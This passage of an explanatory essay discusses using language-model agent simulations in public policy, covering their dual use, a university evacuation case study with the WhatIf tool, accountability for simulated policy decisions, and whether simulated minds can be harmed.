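Luo and colleagues give two examples of this dual use. Planners can use a simulated crowd to find weak points in an evacuation, but an attacker can use it to find where to cause the most harm. A simulation of immigrants could help a government improve access to housing and health care. A hostile government could use it to find the enforcement tactics that would drive out the most people, or cite its forecasts to justify treating some nationalities worse.

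Messages can be misused in the same way. In WhatIf, the evacuation simulator, users can rewrite a public announcement during a run and watch how the agents respond. Planners want the wording that the most people will obey during a tornado, but with a different simulated population, the same procedure could help an office find the wording that deters the most people from claiming a benefit or appealing against a tax bill.

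A manipulator can get by with a less accurate simulator than a council can. The manipulator can send out ten messages suggested by a poor simulator and keep the one that works, while a council that adopts the wrong tax has to live with the consequences for at least a year. The added risk is somewhat limited, because a simulator too inaccurate to guide policy is also a poor guide to manipulation, and because governments and advertisers can already test messages on real people.

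Luo and colleagues want limits on when simulations may inform important decisions, but don't propose restricting the technology itself. Such limits would bind a government that accepts them, but wouldn't stop an attacker or a government that ignores them. Publishing a complete model of a stadium would help an attacker, so the planners could instead publish their assumptions and conclusions and let independent reviewers inspect the model in private.

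### Simulation as an aid to officials' thinking

Officials can also use a simulator without handing the search to a designer. Li, Das and Shirado (2025) spent 16 months developing one with a university's emergency-preparedness staff, as they report in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* Their first version simulated 100 agents spreading rumours online during a lockdown. The staff doubted its value because much of the communication in an emergency is private, so they could not check the simulation against real events. The project therefore switched to the graduation ceremony, which takes place every year and could be watched by everyone.

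At the 2025 ceremony, the researchers saw that more than half of the attendees were family and friends, and that the worst congestion came from students trying to find them. Their simulation had included only students and the coordinators who guide them. They rebuilt it with about 13,000 agents, including families, and used it to compare emergency plans. Opening an unused exit cut the simulated time to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%, while moving the coordinators made little difference.

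The staff adopted two of the researchers' three proposals: training coordinators to guide both nearby and distant groups, and using different procedures for different emergencies. They sent the third, a new exit supported by the impressive figure, to a feasibility review. The staff used the simulation to come up with options but still put a costly physical change through their normal checks.

Li and colleagues later tested WhatIf, which came from the same group, with five staff members. In the individual sessions, the staff created 14 simulations and made 259 changes, such as moving police or blocking a path. On 32 occasions they opened an agent's record, which showed the reasons for its latest decision, and on three they questioned agents directly. Three times, a participant branched off from an earlier run to try a revised plan.

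While simulating a gunman's attack, one participant noticed agents with limited mobility crossing the whole stadium to reach an exit with a ramp. The team had not raised this problem in its earlier tabletop exercises. The discovery led them to question the stadium's layout as well as its evacuation routes.

The staff noticed errors too. During the simulated attack, agents gathered in orderly groups instead of scattering. The same participant questioned them and found that they were waiting for their group to agree before moving. Another participant thought the agents' answers were too similar. Li and colleagues say that WhatIf should not be used to produce calibrated forecasts or final policy recommendations.

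Officials who use a simulation to test options they thought of themselves avoid some of the dangers of automated search, because they can question a strange result before acting on it. An automated designer tries thousands of taxes, too many for anyone to question the simulated households about each one. But this use depends on officials knowing the subject well enough to notice when agents behave oddly. Stories about individual agents can also mislead people in a meeting. The study found that users expected such stories to persuade colleagues more than statistics would, although no real person had done what the stories described.

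The study also does not show that the staff needed a simulation. It had no comparison group, and all five staff members worked for the same organisation. Wheelchair users might have pointed out the missing ramps if the university had asked them. Under Luo and colleagues' participation requirement, they would have helped choose the scenarios from the start.

The university's new procedures are a real but small case of adoption. No government was involved, nobody voted on the objective, and people rather than a designer chose the options. Trott and colleagues wrote in 2021 that policymakers had not taken up machine learning at large, including simulations driven by AI. In 2025, Li and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, policymakers had not integrated simulations with language-model agents into their practice. Such use may have begun later or gone unpublished, but neither paper identifies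 a government that has adopted a policy found through the full voting procedure.

Luo and colleagues expect adoption to be slow, partly because elected officials worry about decisions that voters can trace to them. They cite a 2026 poll in which only 26% of American voters viewed AI positively. They see the delay as a chance to set standards before bad practices become established.

### Who answers for the result

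Luo and colleagues warn that simulations can spread responsibility so widely that nobody accepts it, and that this may be part of their political appeal. Suppose the town adopts the designer's tax and a hundred people lose their jobs. The councillors could blame the forecast, the programmers could say they built what the council ordered, and the officials could say that residents voted for the objective.

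Their remaining precondition is accountability. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who tested the model. Whoever commissions the simulation should not control the testing, and people affected by the policy should have a formal way to contest it. In the United States, they argue, legal challenges over discrimination require a decision that a court can trace to an identifiable party. If the important choices are hidden inside a model, the people harmed may have no such decision to challenge.

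Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish reports on how they built and tested a simulation, whom they consulted, who should interpret the results, and where the simulation has succeeded or failed. Developers would update these reports with each new use. For an automated search, a council should also publish the objectives it left off the ballot, the limits on what the designer could change, the number of policies the search tried, and the forecast for the winning policy.

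A resident can object to a tax for several reasons, and she needs different information for each. The town could divide responsibility like this:

| Her objection | What she needs to see | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| "The ballot left out what I care about." | The objectives considered and the reasons for rejecting them | The officials who wrote the ballot |
| "People like me won't react that way." | The assumptions, the test results and a new run with different assumptions | The modelling team and an independent reviewer |
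| "The council should have rejected this tax." | The forecast and the best alternatives | The councillors who approved it |
| "My bill is wrong." | Her own tax record | The tax office |

A town without AI already handles the last two complaints through elections and tax appeals, but the first two need new procedures. A right to see the code would help few residents, so the council might have to pay for an independent expert to rerun the simulation when enough people object to the same assumption.

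Zhang and colleagues list many of these needs as open problems. They call for AI systems that can explain their recommendations, laws that settle who is responsible and liable, and human experts who can intervene when a policy goes wrong, though they say the experts' exact role is "still to be determined". They add that the method's usefulness depends on including everyone with a stake in the result, and that any real trial should seriously involve people without technical training.

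It is hard to decide when a person must approve a change. If the designer proposes a new tax once a year, the council can vote on each one. But a policy can also be a formula that keeps changing the rules, like Trott and colleagues' learned pandemic policies, which tighten restrictions as infections rise. Voting on every adjustment would be impractical. The council could instead approve the formula and set a range for it, and require a new vote if the formula reaches the edge of that range or its results fall well short of the forecast.

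Councillors' approval means little if they see only one recommendation and lack the time or knowledge to question it. They should at least see what the best alternative policies would do and who would lose under each. A delay before a policy takes effect would give residents time to object, though it would do harm in an emergency.

Trott and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and do not endorse using its policies "for actual policymaking". They say that using their method in practice would require careful thought about how to define social welfare, as well as input from representative stakeholders. This caution is right, but a disclaimer cannot bind users once the code is public, so only the government that uses the code can make sure these requirements are met.

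### Whether simulated people can be harmed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for harm done to conscious beings inside a computer. He worried that an advanced AI might simulate human minds in enough detail to make them conscious, subject them to various conditions to study their reactions, and destroy them when they were no longer useful. A policy search would be especially bad for such minds because the designer deliberately tries ruinous taxes. The argument assumes that the right computation is enough to produce consciousness. The philosopher John Searle rejected that assumption in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), arguing that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Defenders reply that a simulated calculation is still a real calculation, and that a mind may be more like a calculation than like rain. Even if they are right, Bostrom's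 concern is with very detailed simulations, whereas a household in EconGym has only a few financial figures and a program that chooses what to spend and how much to work, and a behaviour clone in the investment game only predicts contributions. Language-model agents are harder to dismiss because nobody has settled whether large language models could be conscious. But a conscious model would also matter morally in its other uses, such as answering emails.
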